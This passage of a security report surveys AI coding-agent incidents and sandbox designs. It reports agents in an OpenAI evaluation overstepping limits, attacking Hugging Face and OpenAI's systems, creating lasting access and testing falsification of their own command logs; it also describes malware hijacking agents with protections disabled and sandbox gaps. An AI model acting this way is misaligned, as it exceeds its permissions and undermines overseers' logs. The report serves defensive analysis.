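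Disclosures are much weaker evidence of how often agents overstep. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not the chance that an agent will attack a real system. Many of the runs may have had no way to reach one, and the search missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. A company can also disclose only what it has recognised. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. The staff on call traced it to agents using the package store as a message board, and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signals that the company missed or didn't act on.

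The METR investigation improved matters but had its own limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues state that they would disclose any removal important to their conclusions. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of them, and they couldn't run the main model themselves.

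Some of the transcripts were also unreliable because agents had experimented with falsifying the recorded results of their own commands. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, and all of these attempts appeared to be small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two accounts conflict at face value, though they may refer to different records.

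METR proposes that a fuller inquiry would need permission to run the models, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The law doesn't yet fill this gap. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. That duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and OpenAI never released the model that led the attack.

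### Persistence for its own sake

None of these records shows an agent seeking persistence for its own sake, and those from ordinary coding work include hardly any persistence at all. Anthropic's classifier has a rule against adding login keys and scheduled jobs, but none of the examples the company gives from its log involves either. Anthropic also reports that in the three incidents it disclosed in July, no model tried to copy itself elsewhere.

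OpenAI's agents created lasting access. Besides the June 26 account, they installed add-ons that gave them continuing control of the package store, and some backed up their notes so the notes would survive a restart. OpenAI treats all of this as a means to passing the evaluation.

The agents' behaviour towards their own runs supports that reading. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs or make them fail their tasks, because the results would help other agents. One with little budget left passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task. An agent that valued its own continuation would presumably have been harder to recruit. Some were reluctant, and one tried to delay after promising to take part, but the reasoning Wijk and colleagues quote is about giving up the remaining budget and the chance to pass.

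The agents that regained administrator access on July 19 ran on a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They succeeded because earlier agents in the group had left usable material in the store. OpenAI notes that they didn't need to plant anything lasting because they could create new administrator credentials at any time. A security team would have had the same cleanup to do whether or not any agent had intended to stay. On a developer's machine, a later session could likewise find and use a broad token or loosened setting that an earlier session left behind.

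The evidence about the agents' motives is weakest for July 19, when they carried out their most successful attack on OpenAI's own computers. METR's investigation stopped at July 13, so OpenAI's account is the only one of what the agents were trying to do that day.

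## Reports of real attacks involving coding agents

By August 2025, attackers were using coding agents against the developers who had installed them. An attacker can use an agent to carry out part of an attack, persist through its configuration files, or steal its keys. The agent itself may behave normally when its keys are stolen.

### The s1ngularity attack

Nx is a build system that many JavaScript and TypeScript developers download from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. One of the project's automated build jobs on GitHub had a flaw from August 21, 2025, according to BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise Nx developer package*. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) explains that attackers exploited the flaw to steal the token Nx used to publish its packages.

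With that token, the attackers began publishing poisoned versions of Nx at about 22:32 UTC on August 26. According to *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), these stayed online for just over five hours. BeyondMachines counts eight poisoned versions of the main package, while a compendium entry, *Nx Build "s1ngularity" Supply Chain Attack*, reports 19 across Nx and its related packages.

Installing a poisoned version of Nx automatically started a script that collected GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets. The script also looked for coding agents already on the machine. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) names Gemini, Claude and Amazon Q, and reports that the malware tried to use them to help find files worth stealing, running them with their built-in protections switched off.

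The malware then posted the secrets it had found to new public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts, where anyone could read them. McCarty reports in *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens in a second phase to make victims' private repositories public.

The stages correspond to ATT&CK techniques roughly as follows.

| Stage | Closest ATT&CK technique |
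|---|---|
| Exploiting the flawed build job | Poisoned Pipeline Execution (T1677) |
| Taking the publishing token | Steal Application Access Token (T1528) |
| Publishing poisoned packages | Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools (T1195.001) |
| Running a script on installation | JavaScript (T1059.007) |
| Giving instructions to the installed agents | Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) |
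| Searching for useful files | File and Directory Discovery (T1083) |
| Collecting secrets | Credentials In Files (T1552.001) and Private Keys (T1552.004) |
| Posting the secrets on GitHub | Exfiltration to Code Repository (T1567.001) |
| Changing the victim's shell settings | Unix Shell Configuration Modification (T1546.004) |
| Using stolen tokens to expose private repositories | Application Access Token (T1550.001) |

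The prompt-injection row is the loosest match because the malware started a new agent session and supplied the whole request, rather than inserting text into a developer's existing conversation with an agent. MITRE added this technique to ATT&CK more than a year after the attack, so an analyst working in 2025 would probably have recorded the step as an ordinary command.

Attackers may use a technique for something other than its usual purpose. ATT&CK lists changes to shell settings under persistence, but the malware added an instruction to them that shuts the computer down. This would disrupt the victim's work without giving the attackers any further access.

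The agents in this attack were hijacked in the sense used here, since they followed an outsider's instructions, but they had little chance of noticing. The malware ran under the developer's account, so its prompts appeared to come from the developer. Similarly, in Anthropic's exercise, an employee unknowingly gave the agent the attacker's emailed prompt. Training an agent to distrust web pages and error messages does not help in such cases, because the instructions arrive as a user's request. The agent can only judge whether the request itself looks harmful.

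### How much damage s1ngularity did

*CVE-2025-10894*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), rates the Nx compromise as critical, at 9.6 out of 10. BeyondMachines reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 leaked files. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a personal blog post, reports 2,180 compromised GitHub accounts, 7,200 exposed repositories and 2,349 verified credentials. The two sets of figures measure different things and are compatible.

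Download counts are a weaker measure of the damage. JFrog reports about 4 million weekly downloads for Nx, and McCarty reports over 15 million for the affected packages. But one developer or build server can download a package many times, and most of a week's downloads fall outside a five-hour window. However, certain versions of the Nx extension for Visual Studio Code fetched the latest Nx automatically, so some developers received a poisoned version without requesting it.

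The claim in the blog post's subtitle that 2,180 developers were hacked "by their own AI assistants" overstates the agents' role. The script could collect tokens and keys on a machine with no coding agent, and none of the totals separates the secrets an agent found from those the script found by itself. Malware can also work from a fixed list of file locations, as TeamPCP's program does. An agent saves the attacker from having to guess where each developer keeps credentials, but how much this helped in August 2025 is unknown. It would probably help more with today's agents, which are better at long searches.

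### A deceived operator

On April 23, 2026, Field Effect, a security company that monitors its customers' computers, detected AMOS Stealer, a program that steals credentials from Macs. The malicious commands had run through a Cursor session using Claude Code. Field Effect believes someone tricked the person operating the agent into having it download and run the malware.

This incident is close to Anthropic's exercise, except that the attacker was real. It is a single case, and Field Effect writes only that it "appears to indicate" a new delivery method. One doubt about the exercise was whether criminals would route an attack through the agent when they could ask the victim to run the command directly, and this case shows that at least one did. A possible reason is that developers are used to agents running commands they don't read.

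### Agent configuration files as a place to persist

The s1ngularity malware used coding agents once and left nothing in their settings. Attackers in 2026 changed the agents' configuration files so that the developer's next session would restart their malware.

In May 2026, a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud did this through npm packages. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer-supported service that tracks attacks, reports that on May 19 someone used a compromised maintainer's account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages. The malware took more than 20 kinds of credentials, including the contents of 1Password and Bitwarden vaults. It persisted through Visual Studio Code's task settings and the Claude Code settings file in the user's home folder, a method investigators had first seen in an earlier wave.

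The location of the Claude Code file matters because settings in a project affect people who open that project, while settings in the home folder apply to all of the developer's projects. Removing the bad package or reinstalling only the project would therefore leave the malicious setting in place.

The Miasma worm, a program that spreads from one account to the next, put its files in software projects. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* examines one malicious change to mantine-datatable, an open-source project. Of the six files the change touched, one contained the malware and the other five served only to launch it, through Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini, Visual Studio Code or the project's own package settings. The change listed GitHub's automation service as its author. The maintainer had lost access to his account, so his wife posted the warning for him.

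On June 5, Miasma reached Microsoft's Azure projects through a contributor's account that attackers had compromised earlier. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations. GitHub was responding to a malicious change in one repository, so the figure is not a count of infections. When a developer opened that repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or Visual Studio Code, the planted files ran a program that collected credentials.

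Both campaigns fit MITRE's Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081), but they mostly didn't rely on instructing a model, which is what makes the technique new. Cursor's rule file does contain instructions for a model, like the rule files in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The other files are settings that launch a program regardless of the model's output, so even a model that resists every prompt injection gives no protection against them. The older ATT&CK entry, Event Triggered Execution (T1546), describes these files just as well, and the familiar remedies apply, namely reviewing changes and not running a stranger's project automatically.

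SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that on June 11, eight days after Miasma planted its malware in public repositories, 123 repositories belonging to 56 accounts still contained a working copy. Nearly all of the repositories that had been cleaned belonged to organisations with a security team. Anyone who downloaded and opened a project that was still infected was at risk.

### Gheist and Testmetest

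*Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes how attackers use developers' stolen tokens in the Gheist campaign, which Wiz has tracked since September 15, 2026. An automated tool uses a stolen GitHub token to add a build job to every repository the token can reach. The job tries to print the repository's secrets into its log. The tool downloads the log and deletes the record of the run seconds later. All of this passes through GitHub's own service, so defenders have no suspicious outside address to block.

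Wiz recovered more than 13,500 planted branches (separate lines of work within a repository) from more than 850 compromised accounts. But few of the visible attacks succeeded. Since July 28, GitHub has held suspicious build jobs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them, and every public Gheist run that Wiz checked was still awaiting approval. The hold doesn't cover private repositories or companies' own GitHub servers, where the jobs did run. In some companies, the tool used several people's tokens within minutes, and hours later someone used the company's cloud credentials to list the contents of its secrets store.

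On October 19, one variant gained a second job, aimed at build machines that companies run themselves. The job searches for private keys, shell history and 31 kinds of token, and queries cloud metadata services. It also tries to reach the host's files from inside a container, which matches Escape to Host (T1611). The job has bugs, and McCarthy and Ramati note that it fails to collect some of the cloud tokens it looks for.

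Gheist is only slightly connected to coding agents. It plants build jobs, not agent configuration files, and no agent carries out any part of the attack. But the 31 kinds of token include keys for Anthropic and other AI providers, so the attackers can also take a developer's agent key.

*Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) discusses Gheist and a separate campaign called Testmetest. Both used stolen developer credentials to steal more secrets and tamper with build jobs. Smith also says the attacks exposed blind spots in the configurations of AI coding assistants. This presumably refers to Testmetest, since Gheist did not touch those configuration files, but too little has been published about Testmetest to determine its technique or scale.

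The tokens were stolen before either campaign began. Wiz traced some to credential-stealing malware and others to earlier attacks on software packages. Of the accounts in Gheist's first phase, 57 had also been victims of the Megalodon campaign in May. Other groups were using the same accounts for different purposes, such as spreading malware through fake cracked software. A token that an agent exposes could therefore be used months later by attackers who had no part in the theft, and the victim would be unlikely to connect the two events.

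### Keys as the thing stolen

Researchers first observed the credential stealer Aoki in 2026. Early versions stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers' data. On October 15, the security company Symantec reported that new versions also steal the keys and session files of AI coding assistants (Coker, 2026, *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*). The targets include Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini, GitHub Copilot, JetBrains AI Assistant and Kiro, along with Amazon cloud credentials.

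According to Symantec, a thief can make money from a stolen AI key by selling it or running up usage at the owner's expense, and can also use it to reach the repositories, cloud services and build systems connected to the account. Theft of a key that only pays for model use mostly costs the owner money, whereas theft of a logged-in session with connected repositories can expose a whole company's code. Symantec also warns that the thief acts under the developer's identity and may pass checks that assume a trusted user.

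Krejsa and Rubín's *Warden Stealer* describes another stealer, besides Aoki, that targets AI agents' data. Boero's (2026) *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions* reports Check Point's findings on Aokigahara, a stealer that takes Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot sessions. The similar names and targets suggest that Aoki and Aokigahara may be the same program.

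In all these cases, the stealer treats the agent's key like a password. In ATT&CK, the theft is usually Credentials In Files, Steal Application Access Token (T1528) or Steal Web Session Cookie (T1539). The model plays no part in the theft, which would work just as well if the developer had installed an agent once and never used it again.

### Mapping incidents: the OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026, MITRE looked for patterns across a group of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act for long periods without a person watching (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). The team matched the behaviour in each incident to ATLAS tactics and techniques, diagrammed the order of the steps, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques on which attackers rely. A defence at a chokepoint should stop several attacks, even if they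 begin and end differently.

The method is sound, but its results can mislead if analysts pool observed attacks with researchers' demonstrations. An observed attack is evidence that somebody found a technique worth using. Researchers choose techniques for their own reasons, such as novelty or a clear result, so a demonstration is evidence only that the technique works. Pooling the two can make a technique look like a chokepoint because researchers like to demonstrate it. Sundar's title refers to the "likeliest" techniques, and only observed attacks can support a claim about likelihood.

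Yang and colleagues built malicious skill files as a demonstration, and nobody lost credentials to them. Field Effect notes separately that AMOS Stealer has used malicious agent skills in real attacks. A map of possible attacks on agents should include both, but only the AMOS Stealer attacks should be counted as real incidents. ATLAS's maturity labels also distinguish Demonstrated from Realized techniques, so an analyst can apply them to each step on the map before looking for chokepoints.

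### What the 832 banned accounts show

The largest set of mapped cases comes from Guru and colleagues, who drew it from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned. It offers far more material than any report on a single campaign and is good evidence of what attackers want from AI.

The analysis provides little evidence about what a coding agent does on a victim's machine, because the people behind these accounts were the agent's users. If one of them asked Claude to write a program that steals browser cookies, the analysis would count a credential-access action even if the agent never had access to a victim's browser. The share of privilege escalation may likewise be low only because attackers had other tools for it or seldom reached that stage.

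An analysis of banned accounts would also tend to miss the s1ngularity attack, because the harmful requests came from the accounts of the victims, honest developers whom Anthropic had no reason to ban. Stolen keys cause a similar problem, since the thief's requests are attributed to the victim's account.

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) uses prompts that attackers had left on their own computers in tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected them. These logs can include accounts that no AI company has banned, so they are a useful check on Anthropic's selection. Like Anthropic's cases, though, they record attackers giving orders to agents that obey them.

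### What case reports miss

An attack enters the record only if somebody notices it, recognises AI's role in it and decides to publish. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* suggests that recognising AI's role is unreliable. In a year of the company's casework, 86 cases were labelled as involving AI. On review, Sophos confirmed that attackers had used AI in only 34 of them, and the other labels were wrong or unprovable. Its analysts' investigations found four more cases that the labels had missed. A security company was already investigating all of these cases, whereas most developers' machines are never investigated.

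The most visible attacks may be the least successful. The s1ngularity attackers posted the stolen data publicly, so outsiders could count it. Gheist's public runs were blocked, while the runs that worked took place in private repositories, which only the owners and investigators they admit can inspect. A hijacked agent that copied one token through a service it was allowed to use would probably leave no public trace.

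Failed attacks are also missing from the record, because nothing happened that anyone needed to report. Some of the agents that the s1ngularity malware started may have refused to help, and some developers may have opened a Miasma repository in a tool that asked before running anything. Without those cases, nobody can calculate a real-world attack success rate to compare with the laboratory ones. GitHub's hold on Gheist is a rare exception, because researchers could still count the blocked jobs.

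Nobody has a reliable count of exposed agents either. For s1ngularity, the count would include every machine that installed a poisoned version during those five hours and had a working, logged-in agent. Neither download figures nor totals of stolen credentials show how many there were. For Miasma, it would include everyone who opened an infected repository in an affected tool, but GitHub can't see this because people open the repositories on their own computers.

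## What sandboxes are designed to block

Most of the attacks described so far depended on the agent, or malware running alongside it, having the developer's full access. A sandbox reduces that access. Several leading coding agents now offer one, but the sandboxes block different things, and those in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot are off by default.

### Three designs

A sandbox can be a set of operating-system rules on the developer's laptop, a virtual machine on the laptop, or a temporary container on someone else's server. Anthropic uses all three, one for each of its main products.

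Claude Code has the lightest design. The laptop's own operating system restricts the agent's commands, through Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, but the commands still work with the developer's real files and tools. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, a sandboxed command can read the whole computer apart from certain denied folders. It can write only to the workspace, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It has no direct network access, and a proxy checks each connection against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, so the first connection to a new domain needs approval.

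Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do local MCP servers and hooks, which are commands defined in a settings file that Claude Code runs at certain moments. On Windows, the sandbox works only if Claude Code runs inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem. If a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed instead of stopping.

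Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. Anthropic decided it couldn't expect office workers to judge shell commands, so it gave Cowork a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement. Commands run in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, files and list of processes, and can access only the folder the user selected and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the laptop's keychain. The virtual machine receives a limited session token, which can be revoked without affecting those credentials.

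In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no part of the program outside it could grant an exception. But the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop that queries the model outside and kept only the commands inside. Anthropic considers this a small loss of security, since the virtual machine still confines the commands. It also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some must work with other programs on the laptop. This second change probably reduces security more, because these servers now run like any other software the user has installed.

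The chat website claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. gVisor handles the code's requests itself so that they don't go straight to the server's kernel. The container's files disappear after the session, and no code runs on the user's machine. Anthropic's security work on claude.ai therefore went mostly into protecting its own servers and keeping customers apart. But an agent with no access to a developer's files can't do much of what people want from a coding agent.

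Hosted coding agents avoid this by bringing the project to the remote machine. Codex, Copilot and Cursor all have cloud versions that work this way, with different defaults from their laptop versions.

### Defaults in Codex, Cursor and Copilot

Codex's sandbox is on by default. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands run on the user's computer could write only to the workspace and temporary folders and had no network access. Codex had to ask before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Inside the workspace, the folders holding Git's records and Codex's own settings were read-only. The page doesn't specify what commands can read outside the workspace. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, that lets users make particular files unreadable, such as those in a folder of private keys.

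OpenAI has also said that its own staff can't choose the Codex setting that removes the sandbox. However, its internal network policy allows destinations the company expects Codex to need, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This is looser than having the network off, which suggests that a fully offline agent is impractical for daily work even at the company that makes it.

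Codex's cloud version works in two phases. During setup, the container can use the network to install software and can access any secrets the user has supplied. OpenAI removes those secrets before the second phase, when the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. A prompt injection that reaches the agent in this phase therefore cannot steal them.

Cursor's recommended mode runs shell commands in a sandbox when it can and sends the rest to a classifier. Cursor's *Run Modes* explains that the agent can read files anywhere on the computer by default, though since October 1, 2026, users have been able to limit reads to the workspace. Commands can write to the workspace and temporary folders and contact a long built-in list of domains, mainly package registries and code-hosting sites, including github.com. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* adds that the user's SSH key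 folder is readable under the default setting and that the sandbox blocks cloud metadata services.

GitHub (2026) released a preview of Copilot's local sandbox on June 2, initially for shell commands only. By late November, the sandbox in Copilot CLI, the command-line version, also restricted MCP servers and the helper programs that analyse code. According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, a sandboxed command can read the project, selected system folders and the folders that developer tools need, but not the whole home folder, and outbound internet access is on.

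Of the laptop sandboxes, Copilot CLI also handles credentials most carefully by default. Commands receive a placeholder instead of the developer's real Git and GitHub credentials, and a proxy substitutes the real ones only in requests to approved destinations. A command that sent the placeholder to an attacker would reveal nothing useful. However, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, commands can by default read package managers' settings, including the tokens stored there. A command that the user allows to run outside the sandbox also gets the real credentials.

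A command in Claude Code's sandbox can therefore read almost any secret but needs approval to send it anywhere. Copilot CLI's sandbox lets commands read far fewer secrets, but they can send what they find almost anywhere.

Copilot's cloud agent runs on a fresh virtual machine if the customer uses GitHub's own machines. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, the agent can reach one repository, write only to branches with its own prefix, and receive only the secrets that the repository's owners have assigned to it. A firewall limits its internet access to GitHub and an approved list of package sources. GitHub warns that the firewall doesn't apply to MCP servers or to the setup steps that run before the agent starts, and that a sophisticated attack may get past it.

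The tables below leave out Google's coding tools because the only source used here for them is a personal blog post, not Google's documentation. The post, *Understanding the Terminal Sandbox for AI Agents*, apparently concerns Google's Antigravity command-line tool and describes a sandbox that, when the user turns it on, cuts off the network.

Most of the vendors' help pages are undated and change often, so the last column gives the date of the archived copy. The Codex copies are the oldest and may be out of date.

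| Agent | On by default? | Reading | Writing | Network | Credentials | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Nearly the whole computer | Workspace and a temporary folder | No domains until approved | Readable unless the user lists them | Anthropic, October 21, 2026 |
| Codex on the laptop | Yes | Outside the workspace, not spelled out | Workspace and temporary folders | Off | Not spelled out | OpenAI, June 7, 2026 |
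| Cursor | Yes, in the recommended mode | Whole computer | Workspace and temporary folders | Built-in list of domains | SSH folder readable | Cursor, November 28, 2026 |
| Copilot CLI | No | Project, system and tool folders | Working folder, Git's records, temporary folders, some caches | Internet on | Placeholders for Git and GitHub; registry tokens readable | GitHub, November 24, 2026 |
| Claude Cowork | Yes | Selected folder and Claude's settings folder | Selected folder, depending on the mode | List of allowed domains | Kept outside the virtual machine | Anthropic, May 2026 |
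| claude.ai | Yes | Container only | Container only | Not spelled out | None from the user's machine | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Codex cloud | Yes | Container only | Container only | Off while the agent works | Removed before the agent starts | OpenAI, June 7, 2026 |
| Copilot cloud agent | Yes | One repository | Its own branches | List of allowed domains | Only those assigned to it | GitHub, August 25, 2026 |

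### Coverage by technique

The next table compares these defaults with the catalogued techniques. It assumes the sandbox is on, the user hasn't approved any exceptions, and the target is the developer's own machine and accounts. The grades apply to shell commands the agent runs, except in the rows on saved notes and connected tools. "Partly" means the sandbox stops some forms of the technique. "Undocumented" means the documentation described above doesn't show whether the sandbox stops the technique.

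The first four agents use operating-system sandboxes on the laptop. Cowork uses a local virtual machine and claude.ai a remote container.

| Technique family | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Copilot CLI | Cowork | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up settings, login keys and editor extensions in the home folder (T1037, T1546, T1547, T1098.004, T1176.002) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
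| Scheduled jobs (T1053) | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Covered | Covered |
| Altered software (T1554) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Covered |
| Lasting changes to project code and build scripts | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Agent configuration files (AML.T0081) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Undocumented | Undocumented | Covered |
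| Saved notes and memory (AML.T0080) | Not covered | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Not covered | Not covered |
| Elevation features (T1548) | Undocumented | Undocumented | Covered | Undocumented | Covered | Covered |
| Flaws in the laptop's kernel (T1068, T1611) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Reading credentials in files, keys, shell history and browser data (T1552.001, T1552.003, T1552.004, T1539) | Not covered | Undocumented | Not covered | Partly | Partly | Covered |
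| Password stores (T1555) | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Partly | Covered | Covered |
| Process memory (T1003) | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Covered | Covered |
| Cloud metadata service (T1552.005) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Sending data out directly | Covered | Covered | Partly | Not covered | Partly | Undocumented |
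| Secrets and false descriptions in connected tools (AML.T0098, AML.T0110) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Partly | Not covered | Not covered |

Sandboxes succeed most clearly in the first row. Shell settings, the list of accepted login keys and editor extensions normally lie in the home folder, outside the workspace, so a rule against writing there blocks changes to all of them without anyone having to recognise an attack. It is less clear whether sandboxes block new scheduled jobs. Operating systems usually store these outside the workspace too, but the vendors don't discuss whether a sandboxed command can create one through a scheduler that is already running.

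A rule about where an agent may write can't protect the workspace, because the agent has to write there. If a hijacked agent adds code to a build script, that code runs the next time the developer builds the project, outside the sandbox and with the developer's full rights. It also runs on the computers of any colleagues who receive the change. The defence is for someone to review the change, as developers already do to catch ordinary bugs.

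Vendors block sandboxed commands from changing some files in the workspace. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor protect Git's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, for example before each commit, but Copilot CLI lets commands write to all of Git's records. Claude Code also protects its own settings, skills and hooks, since a command that could edit them could grant itself permissions or arrange for something to run unsandboxed, but its list of protected files doesn't include the project's main instruction file. Cursor protects its settings files but leaves the folders for rules, skills and agents writable. Experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues used these kinds of file to hijack agents.

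Saved notes are a problem for every sandbox design, including the remote container. On claude.ai, the product's memory of the user remains after the session's files disappear. Anthropic expects this kind of persistence to grow as agents keep more material between sessions, and suggests that products will need classifiers to check the saved material whenever a session starts.

For privilege escalation, the biggest difference between the designs is what they share with the developer's laptop. An operating-system sandbox shares a kernel with the developer's other programs, so a flaw in that kernel could let a command escape. Cowork runs in a virtual machine with its own kernel. An agent with full control of that machine would still face the limits the laptop enforces from outside, and an attacker would need another flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine to escape. claude.ai doesn't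 use the developer's machine, so an escape there would threaten Anthropic and its other customers.

Among the laptop sandboxes, only Cursor's documentation addresses elevation features. Its sandbox blocks commands that need privileged operations, but Cursor then sends them to the classifier, so whether they run depends on the classifier.

The entries in the credential rows follow from what each sandbox lets commands read by default. Where commands can read the whole computer, only the network rules stop secrets from leaving it, and those rules don't stop a secret in the agent's prompt from reaching the model's maker. An agent could also write a secret into a project file that the developer later publishes.

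Claude Code and Cursor both let users close this gap. Claude Code has one setting that blocks reading the home folder outside the workspace and another that hides listed credential files and environment variables. Neither is on by default, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so users have to know where their own secrets are. The vendors may have chosen permissive defaults because development tools expect to find their settings in the home folder, so limiting reads makes more work fail at first.

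Secrets are safer outside the sandbox. A command in Cowork's virtual machine can't read the laptop's keychain, however an attacker words the instruction. Placeholders also stop an attacker from copying the real token, but not from misusing it, so the token's scope matters just as much with placeholders as without them.

File and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic warns that without limits on writing, a command could change a start-up file to gain network access later. Without network limits, it could send out anything it could read. A user who relaxes one limit should therefore check how the other depended on it.

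### Failures that Anthropic disclosed and fixed

The table describes how sandboxes are meant to work, and Anthropic has been unusually open about cases where its own design failed. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received several reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. In three of the reported cases, it read parts of the project's configuration before asking, so an attacker's settings could run a command even if the developer would have refused. Anthropic fixed all three by waiting until the user agrees before reading that configuration.

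No rule about the workspace would have helped here, because Claude Code ran the attacker's command and its hooks run outside the sandbox. The fix also protects only developers who answer the question carefully. The Miasma worm planted similar settings files in genuine projects, and developers have little reason to distrust a project they have worked on for years.

The second class of failure was data leaving through an approved service. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's service, so its network rules allowed that address. An outside researcher's report showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy let the data through because the destination was permitted. Anthropic now rejects requests to its service that don't carry the token issued for that session.

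Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing every function available there, including uploads to anyone's account. This is also a problem for other products, such as Cursor, whose built-in list includes several sites where anyone can open an account and publish files. The s1ngularity malware posted its stolen secrets on GitHub, and the Gheist campaign ran entirely through it, so a rule allowing github.com would have allowed that traffic. Anthropic warns its users that allowing such a broad domain can let data escape, and that its proxy normally relies on the destination name a program supplies and does not inspect the encrypted contents.

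OpenAI's July incident was similar in one respect, since its agents needed access to the package store that gave them a way out.

Anthropic's account of Cowork's failure notes that the standard components, including gVisor and the software that runs the virtual machines, had been dependable, but the proxy Anthropic wrote itself failed. Capable people have attacked established isolation software for years, whereas the program that decides on exceptions to the isolation is often new. A security team comparing coding agents might therefore learn more from asking about the proxy than about the virtual machine.

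### Isolation and the company's security software

Many companies install security software on staff laptops that monitors which programs start and which files they change. This software couldn't monitor what Anthropic's Cowork agent was doing, because the agent runs in a virtual machine that appears to the laptop as a single process. When customers asked about this, Anthropic explained that the isolation that contains the agent also keeps the security software out.

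If an agent in the virtual machine searches the selected folder for passwords, the laptop's Process Creation records, which ATT&CK's detection advice relies on, won't show the commands it used. Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. An agent on a remote server presumably raises the same problem, since the company's software isn't installed there either.

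An operating-system sandbox avoids most of this because commands inside it run as ordinary processes on the laptop. The stronger design may therefore be harder to adopt at a company whose rules require monitoring every computer. The agent's own logs can fill part of the gap if someone turns them on. Codex, for example, can export a record of tool results and approval decisions, but this is off by default.

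### NVIDIA's recommendations

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three controls that the company's red team considers mandatory and six that it recommends. The red team is a group of staff who attack NVIDIA's systems to find weaknesses. The controls are expert advice based on the team's experience, and NVIDIA gives no measurements to support them. They are still a useful comparison because NVIDIA doesn't make any of the agents in the tables.

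The first mandatory control is to block network access except to known-good destinations. Claude Code and Codex meet it by default once their sandboxes are on. Whether Cursor meets it depends on whether a code-hosting site open to everyone counts as known-good. Copilot CLI doesn't meet it until the user adds rules for particular sites or turns off internet access.

The second is to block writes outside the workspace, which all four do apart from temporary folders and, in Copilot CLI, some shared caches.

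None of the four clearly meets the third, which is to block every change to agent configuration files, wherever they are. NVIDIA wants this to include instruction files, and it wants only a person editing the file by hand to be able to change it, not the agent, even with the user's approval. The vendors evidently disagree. Cursor tells users that the easiest way to adjust its permissions file is to ask the agent.

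NVIDIA has the better argument on files that control permissions or start programs, since one careless approval there can undo every other limit. Banning agents from writing instruction files is harder to defend. Developers reasonably ask agents to write them, and a ban would push developers towards pasting in the agent's text themselves, perhaps without reading it.

The recommended controls are further from current defaults:

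- NVIDIA would block reads outside the workspace. Copilot CLI comes closest, while Claude Code and Cursor allow such reads unless the user changes a setting.
- It would put the whole editor inside the sandbox, along with hooks, skills and MCP servers. Copilot CLI includes MCP servers by default. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests running the entire program in a container or virtual machine.
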